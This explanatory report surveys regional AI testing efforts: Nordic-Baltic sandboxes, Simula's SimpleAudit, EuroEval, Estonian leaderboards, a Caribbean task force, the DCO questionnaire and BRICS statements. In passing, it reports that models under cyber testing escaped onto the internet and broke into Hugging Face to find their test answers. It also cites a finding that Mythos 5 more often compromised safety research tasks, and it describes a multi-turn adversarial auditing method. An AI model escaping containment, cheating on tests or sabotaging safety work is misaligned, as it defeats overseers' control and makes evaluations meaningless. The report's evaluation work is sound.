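The Nordic AI Union is a separate study of what a joint Nordic-Baltic regulatory sandbox would require. Altti Lagstedt of Haaga-Helia University of Applied Sciences in Finland leads the study, which the Council of Ministers commissioned and funded. The team planned four workshops with companies, regulators and support organisations, and held the first in Estonia in January 2026. The team was to report to the Council of Ministers by May, according to *Joining forces in developing AI ecosystem* (2026) by NeIC, a Nordic organisation for shared research computing.

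The study's conclusions do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the team recommended a joint sandbox. Shortly before the study ended, Lähdemäki told GRIP that New Nordics AI would build on it. Lagstedt also co-wrote a separate legal article, *Developing Regulatory Sandboxes* (Jokinen, Lagstedt and colleagues, 2026), on what the AI Act means for companies and regulators that use sandboxes.

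A joint scheme makes practical sense. The AI Act requires each EU country to have a sandbox, but countries can set one up together. Suppose an Estonian company wants to sell Finnish and Swedish hospitals a tool that decides which patients to treat first. With separate sandboxes, officials in the three countries might interpret the law differently, and the company might choose the most lenient country. In a joint sandbox, the three regulators could agree on one trial, supervise it together and use the same results.

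But a sandbox has limits as a testing body. Participation is voluntary, so companies may stay away to protect confidential information. A successful trial does not prove that a product complies with the Act. As in Latin America, regulators would also learn little about large foreign models from a sandbox.

In GRIP's *New Nordics AI brings innovation to the Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation*, Cecilia Leveaux of the Council of Ministers points out that many small companies will never use a sandbox but still need help with the rules. She sees the AI Act Implementation Network as a way to reach them. The sandbox and the network could use the same tests, with regulators supervising trials in the sandbox and companies running the tests themselves elsewhere.

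### Does EU law make a regional testing body unnecessary?

Six of the eight states are in the EU, which may explain why their governments have shown little interest in a regional testing body. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules, while the EU's AI Office directly enforces those for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Roschier's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

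Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the developer's documents aren't enough to establish compliance, or if the office is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can also demand access to the model. A Nordic-Baltic body would have neither power unless governments or the EU gave it one. If such a body tested the same models for the same dangers, it would repeat the office's work with less money and less access.

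The AI Office's role is a weaker argument against testing the products that people in the region use. A Latvian ministry might, for example, put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about benefits. If the chatbot only gives information and does not decide who is eligible, the Act's strict rules for high-risk systems usually won't apply. The ministry must make clear that people are talking to a machine, but the Act does not require an independent test of the answers. The AI Office is also unlikely to check whether the underlying model answers questions about Latvian benefit rules correctly, since it supervises models for 27 countries.

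National authorities will also have more to test once the rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, take effect. A shared team of engineers would support EU law instead of competing with it.

Norway and Iceland are outside the EU but belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much of the EU's market law to them. The AI Act applies there only once a joint committee of the EU and the EEA countries has added it to the EEA agreement and each country has put it into national law. Norway consulted on a draft AI law in 2025. It is unclear whether either country has completed both steps, but their companies must already follow the Act when they sell AI systems in the EU.

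Officials from both countries already work on the Act with their neighbours in the Nordic-Baltic Working Group on EU Regulation, or NoBaReg. In April 2025 they met in Copenhagen and heard about a European meeting on supervising AI, according to NoBaReg's *Annotated agenda* (2025). They met there again in November to discuss the EU's plans to simplify its digital laws. The group compares how countries interpret and apply the rules, and could also tell a testing team which products the region's regulators found hardest to assess.

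### Calls for testing in autumn 2026

The strongest support for independent testing has come from heads of state and government. On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a call for control of the most advanced AI models. They wanted developers to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access. They also asked governments and regional organisations to make sure that countries everywhere have access to "trusted evaluation". They asked UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards and help verify compliance.

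Leaders from Denmark, Estonia, Iceland and Latvia also signed. The list of signatories in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) includes no leader from Sweden, Lithuania or Latin America, although other leaders could still add their names. The signatories did not propose a Nordic-Baltic institute, and their political appeal does not oblige them to pay for one.

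Norway will chair Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, and its digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced on 6 November that the safety of the most advanced models would be his main priority. He intends to follow up the September call, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The Council of Ministers' grant to New Nordics AI runs to the end of 2027, so ministers will have to consider the centre's future while Norway is chair. That would be a natural time to decide whether the centre should have a role in testing.

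On the same day, the region's digital ministers agreed in a joint statement that their countries had become too dependent on a few providers of critical digital services. They proposed measures such as buying cloud connections together and protecting undersea cables. Independent tests would also help, because a government that wants to change suppliers needs to know whether another supplier's model works well enough.

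Individual countries have gone further than the group. On 9 November, Finland joined other governments and AI companies in a pledge to check whether leading models have dangerous capabilities and to alert one another to serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Three days later in Oslo, Micaelsen and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, signed a statement of intent for Norway and Britain to explore joint AI testing and secure computing for public services (Teige, 2026, *Norway and Britain's AI Pact*).

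The British agreement could be the quickest way for a Nordic country to learn how to run dangerous-capability evaluations, because the AI Security Institute already has the staff and methods. But it is only an agreement to explore the idea, and Britain may not be allowed to share unreleased models that developers have let the institute test. The other seven countries would benefit most if Norway got permission to pass on the methods and at least a summary of the results.

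Computing power may become easier to find. In November a consortium led by Nokia and Telia proposed a network of AI computing sites in Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia, according to The Baltic Review's *Nordic-Baltic AI Gigafactory consortium links Finland, Sweden and the Baltics* (2026). If the companies build it, governments could reserve part of it for testing. Dangerous-capability evaluations would also need a sealed environment, so ordinary rented computers would not be enough. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test.

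### A proposal to build models together

Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University and Rafael Andersson Lipcsey propose a larger project, in which medium-sized economies would build advanced models together. In *Access is Not Safety*, published in August 2026, they describe the July escape and argue that countries cannot make AI safe just by getting access to foreign models, but also need a say in how developers train and test them.

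Their main example of dependence is Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities. On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and it lifted the order only on 1 July. European testers partway through an evaluation would have had to stop, however good their staff and test sets were.

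Under the proposal, a small group of countries would start by sharing chips, electricity, researchers and data, and would decide together how to train and control the model. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers. Newer training methods let data centres in different countries train the same model, so the partners would not have to put all their chips in one place.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge serious obstacles. Europe has about a tenth of the United States' operational AI computing power, and nobody has yet shown that the most promising distributed training methods work for the largest models. They also accept that a multinational developer would not automatically put safety first. It might face less commercial pressure than a private company, but its member governments would still want a competitive model in return for their money.

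A partnership could never lose access to its own model, and its testers could examine the model throughout training. This would solve one of the hardest problems for an outside evaluator, but it would cost far more than a testing institute. The partners would also be judging a product they had paid for, so they would still need independent testers. People in the region would probably keep using American and Chinese models, which would also need testing.

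## Who tests language models in the Nordic and Baltic countries?

Research institutes and universities do most of the public testing of language models in the region. Three stand out: the research organisation Simula in Oslo, the Alexandra Institute in Denmark, and the government-sponsored Institute of the Estonian Language. All three have staff and methods, and they publish results. But no Nordic or Baltic body appears to have tested one of the leading models before its release.

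### How Simula tests a chatbot in Norwegian

Simula set up its Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) in February 2026. The centre tested 21 language models for a report on AI in Norway that it launched in August, according to Simula's *State of AI in Norway*. Most of the models seem to be versions of Borealis, a family of Norwegian models that the National Library of Norway (2026) built on Google's Gemma 3. The results are therefore more informative about Norwegian models than about the foreign chatbots that most Norwegians use.

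The centre used its own free software, SimpleAudit, which uses three language models in different roles. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

1. Researchers write scenarios around Norwegian life, such as a question about welfare benefits or the electronic identity system BankID.
2. One model, the auditor, plays a persistent user. It makes a realistic request, then rephrases, insists and appeals to honesty over several turns.
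3. The model under test, the target, answers each message.
4. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and gives it a grade from 0 (a critical failure) to 4 (safe).
5. The software repeats every test ten times, because replies vary.

The overall score runs from 0 to 100. For N scenarios with grades s₁ to s_N, it is:

score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ 4N

Across four scenarios, a model that gets grade 2 every time scores 50, and so does a model that gets 4 twice and 0 twice, although it fails critically half the time. Simula therefore reports the share of critical failures separately.

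The software has no answer key, so Gautam and colleagues had to show that its scores are meaningful. They compared ordinary models with copies that researchers had altered so that they would not refuse requests. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a run on an ordinary model scored higher than a run on an altered one at least 89 per cent of the time. The choice of target also explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of auditor or judge did.

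Their evidence that ten runs are enough is weaker. A single run of an ordinary model was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, and an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. But the nine runs came from the same ten, and leaving out one run of ten always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it. So the 0.9 follows from the arithmetic, as 8.3 divided by nine. A fresh set of ten runs could differ from the first by several points.

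If the auditor is too weak for the models under test, it finds few faults, and if it is too strong, every model scores near zero and the differences disappear. Small judges are also unreliable. The smallest missed 44 per cent of the serious failures that a much stronger model found, while the two largest local judges missed about 10 per cent. The researchers have not yet checked the grades against human judgement.

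### Is the Norwegian model safer?

Gautam and colleagues used the method to compare Borealis with Gemma 3 on 36 Norwegian scenarios. The Gemma scores below are derived from the differences they report.

| Model size (parameters) | Borealis score | Gemma 3 score | Difference in score | Difference in critical failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 3.8 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
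| 4 billion | 27.9 | 13.7 | +14.2 | −23.9 |
| 12 billion | 42.3 | 35.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 |
| 27 billion | 43.7 | 37.7 | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Among the largest models, Borealis leads Gemma by 6 points. Borealis's scores over ten runs had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 5 points. If Gemma's scores varied as much, the 95 per cent range for the lead would be roughly 1 to 11 points, so random variation between runs probably does not explain it. The 1.4-point improvement from the 12-billion-parameter Borealis to the 27-billion-parameter version is much less certain, and a new set of runs could reverse it.

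These ranges cover only the variation between runs of the same 36 scenarios. Different scenarios could produce a different result, and the ranking already varies by subject. Borealis did better than Gemma on healthcare and public services, but had more critical failures on questions about language at three of the four sizes. The best model in the table passed only 21.7 per cent of its tests.

The August report found a similar pattern. Borealis models scored up to 22.8 points higher than their Gemma originals on healthcare, but the two largest scored 3.5 to 5.1 points lower on resisting a user who confidently insisted on something false. Michael Riegler, who led the work, suspects that training the models to follow instructions in Norwegian made them more likely to go along with users.

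All the models had trouble with confident falsehoods. In the hardest medical cases, 85 to 92 per cent of replies were critical failures. Many models started with a correct answer but abandoned it under pressure, so a single-question test would have made them look safer. The auditor was trying to cause failures, and the models had none of the filters a finished product would normally include, so the results do not show how often an ordinary patient would get bad advice. Simula recommends connecting health chatbots to official sources, checking every turn of a conversation, and programming the chatbots to direct emergencies to the ambulance number, 113.

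A high score on a language test is no substitute for this work. Simula's earlier *Safety evaluation of language models for Norwegian deployment* found that some small models with good language scores had the most critical failures. It covered only five models, which is too few to establish a general rule but enough to show that a ministry should not choose a chatbot based only on how well it handles Norwegian.

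Another Norwegian safety benchmark, TryggLLM, relies more on people. Four native speakers wrote prompts, two in Bokmål and two in Nynorsk, the country's written standards. Touileb (2026) reports that human graders found 18 to 48 per cent of replies from existing open Norwegian models unsafe. Simula could run its judge on the same replies to measure how often the judge agrees with human graders.

### What the centre found in developers' safety documents

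CAISS also reviewed system cards, the technical reports in which developers describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It compared Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not test the models themselves, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

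Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's best results because they depended on private test methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. The card included a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. CAISS complained that Anthropic had placed this and other safety setbacks under a reassuring headline. It also criticised a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user.

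The reviewers found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about how its models compare with competitors'. They concluded that buyers should not treat a system card as independent assurance. The review supports that conclusion, but the British finding also shows the review's limits, because CAISS could criticise how Anthropic presented the finding but could not have produced it without access to the model.

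### Who pays for the centre, and who asked for it?

Simula does not name a dedicated funder for CAISS, although its *Research Centres* credits a ministry with funding its centre for public-sector digitalisation. When Simula announced CAISS, it mentioned related grants, including one for a national centre on ethical AI, and said it hoped to expand with public and private partners. Some of the testing ran on eX3, an experimental computer that the Research Council of Norway funds.

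The centre does not appear to have a government mandate either, and no ministry has to act on its findings. It describes itself as independent and wants to advise the authorities on national security. It has some useful contacts in government. An employee of the Norwegian Directorate of Health co-wrote the SimpleAudit method, and a state secretary from the digitalisation ministry joined the panel that debated the August report.

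Tellef Raabe and Aksel Sterri of the Norwegian Computing Center have proposed a national AI safety agency to test the models Norway depends on. In *Norway Shouldn’t Just Test AI Models*, Thaulow and Gulla agree that the country needs tests but argue that it should also develop specialised models for its own industries. A small country could both test and develop models under separate management.

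### How EuroEval ranks models

EuroEval is the region's most widely shared set of tests. It began as ScandEval, a benchmark for Danish, Swedish, Norwegian, Icelandic and Faroese, and covered 18 European languages by October 2025. It measures capability, with tasks such as:

- deciding whether a text is positive, neutral or negative;
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical;
- finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text;
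- answering questions about a passage;
- summarising, and answering questions that need general knowledge or common sense.

*Encoder vs Decoder* (Nielsen, Enevoldsen and Schneider-Kamp, 2024) describes how the software scores a model. For each dataset, the software shows the model a few solved examples, usually between 4 and 12, then tests it on a sample of up to 2,048 items. It draws the sample with replacement, so some items can appear more than once and others not at all. It repeats this ten times with different examples and samples to show how much the score depends on which ones were drawn.

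The software then combines the results into a rank score. The best model on a dataset gets 1. If the next model is not significantly worse, it also gets 1. Otherwise the software divides the gap between them by the standard deviation of all the models' scores and adds the result to 1. With scores of 70 and 62 and a standard deviation of 10, for example, the second model gets 1 + 8/10, or 1.8. A model's overall rank score is its average across the datasets, and lower is better.

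This method stops a trivial difference from deciding a ranking, but a rank score only compares models with one another. A model with a score of 1 is among the best available, yet even the best models might be too poor for a hospital to use.

### A small Danish model and a conflict of interest

In August 2026 a Danish team announced Mimir, a model with 1 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models* (Lundgreen, 2026) reports that Mimir performed on a par with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is more than 100 times larger, on EuroEval's Danish tests. The announcement gives no margin of error, so "on a par" could mean that the models are equally good or that the tests could not detect a difference.

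Mimir's training also included tasks such as summarising texts and finding errors, which resemble some of EuroEval's. Mimir may therefore do less well on tasks that are less like the benchmark's. *Encoder vs Decoder* has three authors, all of whom helped to build Mimir. One of them is EuroEval's maintainer, Dan Saattrup Smart, who published the paper under the name Nielsen. There is no sign that they favoured their own model, and anyone can download the tests and rerun them. Still, a government choosing between Mimir and a competitor should ask someone outside the team to rerun the tests.

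Smart works at the Alexandra Institute, a Danish technology institute that says it is behind EuroEval. The project depends heavily on him. By August 2025, he had submitted 96 of the 129 proposed changes to its code, according to Ecosyste.ms' *euroeval*. EuroEval is very active, though, and PyPI, a site that distributes software, lists 40 new versions between May 2025 and April 2026.

No single organisation seems to pay for EuroEval. Volunteers contribute code and datasets. According to the project's software page, Google and OpenAI gave it credits to use their models, and the Icelandic company Miðeind and several others also sponsor it. The Danish state gave DKK 30.7 million to a related project, Danish Foundation Models, which is behind Mimir, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Ministry of Digital Affairs grants a total of 30.7 Million*. The grant is slightly larger than the three-year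 grant New Nordics AI received. Danish Foundation Models, which has the Alexandra Institute as a partner, also develops Danish benchmarks.

### When the test questions are wrong

Software can translate a benchmark into another language for little money, but the translated test may be worthless. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined samples from 12 Icelandic test sets, most of which are included in EuroEval's software. Three linguists marked each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

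They found no valid items in their sample of the machine-translated HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In EuroEval's machine-translated version of ARC, a science test, 20 per cent of the sampled items were valid, compared with 55 per cent in Miðeind's localised version. WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted, had no severely flawed items in the sample. In a reading test that was supposedly free of machine translation, the correct answer, the country Turkey, appeared as "kalkúnn", the Icelandic word for the bird.

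EuroEval classes the worst of these sets as unofficial and so leaves them out of its public Icelandic ranking. But the ranking included NQiI, a question set in which the auditors also found mistakes. One item asked for the capital of Bolivia but supplied a text about Kim Jong-un.

People need to check the test questions for every small language, so checking them would be a sensible first job for the language-model network that New Nordics AI set up. Latin American teams could also use the EuroEval software, since it supports Spanish and Portuguese and has instructions for adding datasets, but they would need to supply questions from their own countries.

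### Tests for Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian

Estonia has gone furthest of the three Baltic states in testing language models. The Institute of the Estonian Language runs a leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* (roughly, "yardstick for language models"), that combines six benchmarks. Their subjects include idioms, terminology, language advice and general knowledge, and one benchmark measures resistance to propaganda. The institute publishes the data behind the scores.

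The propaganda test ranks dozens of models on whether they avoid taking positions on topics in Russia's strategic narratives, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). This safety benchmark comes from a government-sponsored body and has published results, which is unusual among the groups of states examined so far. Latvia and Lithuania face similar propaganda and could adapt the questions.

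The leaderboard's overall score is a simple average of whichever benchmarks the institute has run on a model, so it can mislead when models have been tested on different benchmarks. A model that scores 90 on five tests and 30 on propaganda averages 80. An equally vulnerable model with the same five scores that has not been tested on propaganda would average 90 and rank above it. A ministry should compare models only on tests that the institute has run on all of them.

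The University of Tartu runs a second Estonian leaderboard, where users can compare models' replies to the same prompt. *Small Languages, Big Models* (Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik, 2026) reports that as many as 63 per cent of Estonian users get incorrect or distorted answers from the most popular models. This is the share of users who get such answers, not the share of answers that are wrong.

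Estonia hopes to improve foreign models by giving their developers more Estonian text, and Meta was among the first companies to express interest. Aedmaa and Uiboaed (2025) reported in *Advancing Language Resources* that the Institute of the Estonian Language had collected 8.03 billion words by November 2025, just over half its target. The institute will have to keep its test questions out of this text.

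Lithuania and Latvia prefer to keep more control over their language data. In 2024, Lithuania announced more than €12 million for AI in Lithuanian, including tools to detect disinformation. Latvia runs Hugo.lv, a state platform that translates documents and recognises speech. Both programmes mainly build language tools. Public leaderboards run by Latvian or Lithuanian institutions are hard to find. However, *MultiWikiQA* (2025), a reading test that uses EuroEval's software, is a step towards wider coverage, with evaluations in 261 languages. A language model generated its questions, and Ingimundarson and colleagues judged fewer than half of the Icelandic questions they sampled to be valid.

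### Nordic AIR and shared computers

The region's universities also have a formal partnership, the Nordic AI Research, Education, and Innovation Partnership (Nordic AIR). Leaders of five national AI research centres, one from each Nordic country, signed a memorandum in Stockholm in February 2025 to create it. The Swedish member, WASP, says the centres bring together several thousand researchers. The centres plan to share experience and to research and teach together. The memorandum does not appear to give them a role in testing models, and no Baltic centre signed it.

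Nordic AIR could still help a testing body find staff. Klas Pettersen, who signed for Norway's research consortium, NORA, also co-authored the SimpleAudit method. Colleagues in the other four countries could write scenarios for their own welfare systems and have local experts check the grades.

Computing power is unlikely to hold back this kind of work. The comparison of Borealis and Gemma ran eight models through 36 five-turn scenarios ten times each, producing 14,400 replies from the models under test. The researchers ran everything on Norwegian machines, some owned by Sigma2, the national provider of research computing. Sigma2 also gives Norwegian researchers time on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, which a University of Oslo group used to train language models, according to *Big steps towards a Norwegian answer to ChatGPT* (Aakre, 2024).

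Evaluators can use such machines to run open-weight models many times without sending sensitive prompts to a foreign company. A hospital could even run SimpleAudit on its own computers. But a supercomputer doesn't help with closed models, which testers need accounts and credits to use. Even EuroEval relies on Google and OpenAI for access to their models.

### Has anyone in the region tested a frontier model before release?

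No Nordic or Baltic body is publicly known to have tested one of the most advanced models before its release. Developers in the region test their own models, which are far less capable than the leading American ones. The National Library of Norway, for example, evaluates its Borealis models with its own test suite and with NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian datasets.

The region's public tests also cover few of the dangers that worry safety institutes most. EuroEval can help a Danish agency find a model that summarises letters well, and SimpleAudit can show which model is more likely to give a Norwegian patient dangerous advice. Neither tests models for dangerous capabilities, and the Latin American benchmarks don't either.

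This is most likely to change at Simula. The safety department at its centre, CAISS, concentrates on systems already in use, but the centre also has a security department under Leon Moonen that studies deliberate attacks, and its work includes simulated cyberattacks. The centre's researchers would be obvious candidates for the joint tests that Norway and Britain agreed in November to explore. They could offer the British institute a tested way to find out how models behave in Norwegian, which it lacks.

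## Have Caribbean, Gulf or BRICS states built shared testing?

Governments in the Caribbean, the Gulf and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies) have worked on joint approaches to AI. Their main documents contain recommendations, guidelines and a self-assessment questionnaire, but no results from testing an AI system. Most Caribbean countries are too small to maintain a testing team like Simula's in Oslo, so they have more to gain from pooling their resources.

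### A Caribbean task force with a one-year mandate

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) has 15 members, most with well under a million people. The region's AI task force belongs to the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU), a separate intergovernmental body, and began work in July 2025 (*CTU Caribbean AI Task Force Launched*, 2025). In October, ministers approved its one-year mandate to recommend common AI policies and coordinate a regional forum.

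More than 35 people took part in the Caribbean AI Task Force, including officials, telecommunications regulators, academics and company executives. They published their conclusions in its *Final Report* (2026) that July. The ITU and the CARICOM Secretariat supported the work, according to the University of the West Indies at St. Augustine.

The task force deliberately left costs and budgets to the organisations that would carry out its proposals. It reported no tests of AI systems, and its mandate has ended. CARICOM has no AI agreement of its own, although four of its members signed the 2023 Santiago declaration.

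The task force built on UNESCO's 2021 *Caribbean Artificial Intelligence Policy Roadmap*. UNESCO consulted more than 1,000 people and organisations for the roadmap and updated it in 2024. The roadmap is meant to help policymakers govern AI, not to test systems.

One of the Caribbean AI Task Force's recommendations would require testing AI systems before public bodies use them, to check whether they work equally well across Caribbean languages, dialects and groups of people. The task force reports that speech and language models do measurably worse on Caribbean English and Creoles, though it gives no error rates.

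A shared test could begin with speech-recognition software for a government helpline. Five countries could each record 100 volunteers making typical requests, transcribe the requests, and count the words the software got wrong. If it got 8 per cent of words wrong in Barbados and 25 per cent in Jamaica, the Jamaican ministry would know to keep more human operators.

Voice recordings are personal data, which makes them harder to share. Eleven CARICOM members have passed data protection laws, but Saint Vincent and the Grenadines has never brought its 2003 law into force, and Trinidad and Tobago has no functioning regulator. For now, each country could keep its own recordings, run the test locally and share only the error rates.

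The task force also wants governments to write basic auditing rights into public contracts and share what they learn from pilots. It points out that no CARICOM state is a big enough customer to demand special audits from a large AI company. Fifteen governments using the same contract clause would have more bargaining power.

### Why a specialist team is too much for Grenada

Grenada has about 117,000 people. If it hired ten evaluators, Britain would need about 5,900 to have as many per person. The British institute has a technical staff of more than 100, which is proportionate to one person in Grenada working about one day a week.

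The cost is just as disproportionate. Australia's small institute costs an average of A$7.5 million a year, which is about 27 cents per Australian but would be A$64 per person in Grenada.

One full-time evaluator could not run a testing programme alone. Testing a chatbot takes software skills, graders who know the subject and a second person to check the results, and with a team of one, testing would stop when that person left. The government also needs similar specialists for other work. Grenada passed a data protection law in 2023, but the Caribbean AI Task Force reported that the body meant to enforce it was not yet operating.

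Craig Ramlal, who chaired the task force, argues that the "minimum viable scale" for the Caribbean's response to AI is regional. About 7.1 million people live in the English- and Dutch-speaking Caribbean. If these countries jointly funded a budget equal to the Australian one, split by population, Grenada would pay around A$124,000 a year. The same money might employ one specialist in Grenada.

Pooling could also save more money here than in the earlier formula, which assumed that every country paid separately to adapt a test. Much of the Caribbean uses English, has similar laws and takes the school exams of the Caribbean Examinations Council. If testers used those exams to test an AI tutor, the test would need few changes between Grenada and Barbados. They would mainly have to adapt it for pupils who write or speak in different Creoles.

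Donors already finance shared digital projects in the region, such as the US$94 million digital transformation programme of the World Bank and the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States. One per cent of a programme of that size, US$940,000, would pay three evaluators for three years at an assumed US$100,000 each per year. They could work at the University of the West Indies' new AI Innovation Centre, which Ramlal directs.

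A joint team might still neglect the smallest countries, since a test for Jamaica would help far more people than one for Grenada. The member states could prevent this by letting each country choose at least one test a year, regardless of how much it paid.

### How the Digital Cooperation Organization's Evaluator works

Five of the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia) also belong to the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), based in Riyadh. The DCO's 16 members also include Bangladesh, Greece, Nigeria and Pakistan. The Gulf Cooperation Council attended the DCO's assembly in Kuwait in February 2026, but ministers did not give it a role in testing AI.

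The main AI tool of the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) is its AI Ethics Evaluator, an online questionnaire about risks to human rights. The DCO's *Responsible and Ethical AI* (2025) describes the process.

1. A user registers, selects a country and describes the AI system. The DCO collects these details for statistics, and they do not change the questions.
2. The user chooses one of two questionnaires. One is for developers, who build AI systems, and the other is for deployers, who use them at work.
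3. The user answers questions about six areas: accountability, transparency, discrimination, privacy, environmental impact and human welfare. The answers produce ratings from 1 to 5 for how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. Users can mark a question as not applicable.
4. For each area, the software averages the severity ratings and the likelihood ratings, then multiplies the two averages.
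5. The user receives a chart and a report with recommendations, which become more demanding as the score rises.

The calculation is therefore:

risk score = average severity × average likelihood

A score of 1 or 2 is low, anything above 2 and up to 9 is medium, and anything above 9 is high. In one of the DCO's examples, a privacy risk with a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 3 scores 12, which is high.

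The bands lean towards caution. Of the 25 possible pairs of whole-number ratings, three give a low score, 12 a medium one and ten a high one. But averaging can hide a serious problem. If a hospital's chatbot has four privacy risks, for example, the average can hide the worst of them, which is that it regularly reveals patients' records.

| Privacy risk | Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood |
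|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals patients' records | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Three minor risks, each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average for the whole area | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The hospital would get a medium rating for privacy, although one risk has the highest possible score. The DCO keeps the six areas separate so that a good result in one cannot make up for a bad result in another. It could apply the same reasoning within each area by also reporting the worst single risk.

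### Why a self-assessment is not an independent test

The likelihood rating is the weakest part of the method, because users often have to guess it. The DCO suggests that a developer of recruitment software could use the Evaluator to look for discrimination. If the developer rates the severity as 4 and the likelihood as 2, the score is 8, a medium risk.

An independent tester could submit each of 500 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. If the software shortlisted 200 of the men and only 150 of the women, the tester would have strong evidence of discrimination. The likelihood rating should then be 5, which would raise the score to 20, a high risk.

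A developer also has an interest in a low score. The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) describes no step in which an outsider checks the answers, so a company could change them until the score fell. Underestimating the risk would also delay the next check, because the DCO recommends a full reassessment every six months for high-risk systems, every 12 months for medium-risk systems and every 18 months for low-risk systems.

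Self-assessment can still provide information that an outsider can't get by prompting a chatbot, such as how long a company keeps personal data, who reviews the software's decisions and what staff do when it fails. A questionnaire also costs little and needs no agreement with the model's developer. A small ministry could use one to decide which of its systems most need an independent test.

The DCO does not guarantee the accuracy of the tool's results, and it says AI systems may still need "their own rigorous safety and performance assessments". Its recommendations include testing how a system performs for different groups, but the company or ministry must run those tests itself or pay someone else to do so.

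### What followed the Evaluator's launch

By December 2024, the DCO was developing the tool with the consultancy Access Partnership (Digital Watch, *Day 0 Event #173 Building Ethical AI*). The tool launched in Geneva on 10 July 2025 (Digital Cooperation Organization, 2025).

In the Digital Cooperation Organization's *Kuwait Declaration* (2026), ministers welcomed the Evaluator's deployment and reported that AI-REAL, an online tool for assessing a country's readiness for AI, was operating in eight member states. They gave no results from either tool, and the number of companies or ministries that have used the Evaluator is hard to find. The online summary of the organization's *DCO Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions US$700 million in digital investment commitments but no staff or budget for AI evaluation.

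The organisation would still be a better base for shared testing than a series of summits. It has a permanent secretariat, and in Kuwait its members adopted model contract terms for transferring data between countries, which testers could use to share test sets. Because Evaluator users state their country and the system's purpose, the DCO could also count which kinds of product most often receive high scores. If recruitment software received the most high scores in several countries, those countries could pay for one joint test of it.

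### What BRICS leaders agreed

In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a joint statement on AI governance. It sets out guidelines on subjects such as data, jobs, discrimination and access to technology, but does not cover military uses. The leaders wanted the United Nations to be at the centre of global AI governance and each country to keep the right to make its own rules.

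The leaders came closest to testing in a passage on bias, where they called for robust tools to find errors and discrimination, and for "independent audit mechanisms". They did not say who would do the audits or which systems would be audited, and they did not set up a testing body or commit staff or money. They also wanted AI systems designed so that people can detect and prevent misuse for fraud and cyberattacks, but did not propose dangerous-capability evaluations to check whether the designs work.

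BRICS has continued to discuss AI under India's chairmanship in 2026. Foreign ministers meeting in New Delhi in May called for cooperation to widen access to AI resources, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. In a September declaration, leaders recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development, as Zhang (2026) reported in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*.

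There is also a China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025) reports that its logo was on display in Shanghai in May 2025. The center's name suggests a focus on developing AI, and it is unclear whether it tests any systems for the group.

BRICS has resources that the Caribbean lacks. Brazil, China, India and Russia all have powerful supercomputers, and Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. These resources would be more than enough to build a joint safety benchmark in Portuguese, Hindi, Russian and Chinese.

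Political trust would be harder to find. Members would have to let a joint team publish bad results about Chinese models, even though China is the group's largest economy. Dangerous-capability evaluations would be even harder, because India and China would have to show each other secret test material on cyberattacks or weapons. The leaders said in 2025 that countries must avoid duplicating AI governance efforts "at all costs", so some members might prefer to leave testing to a UN body.
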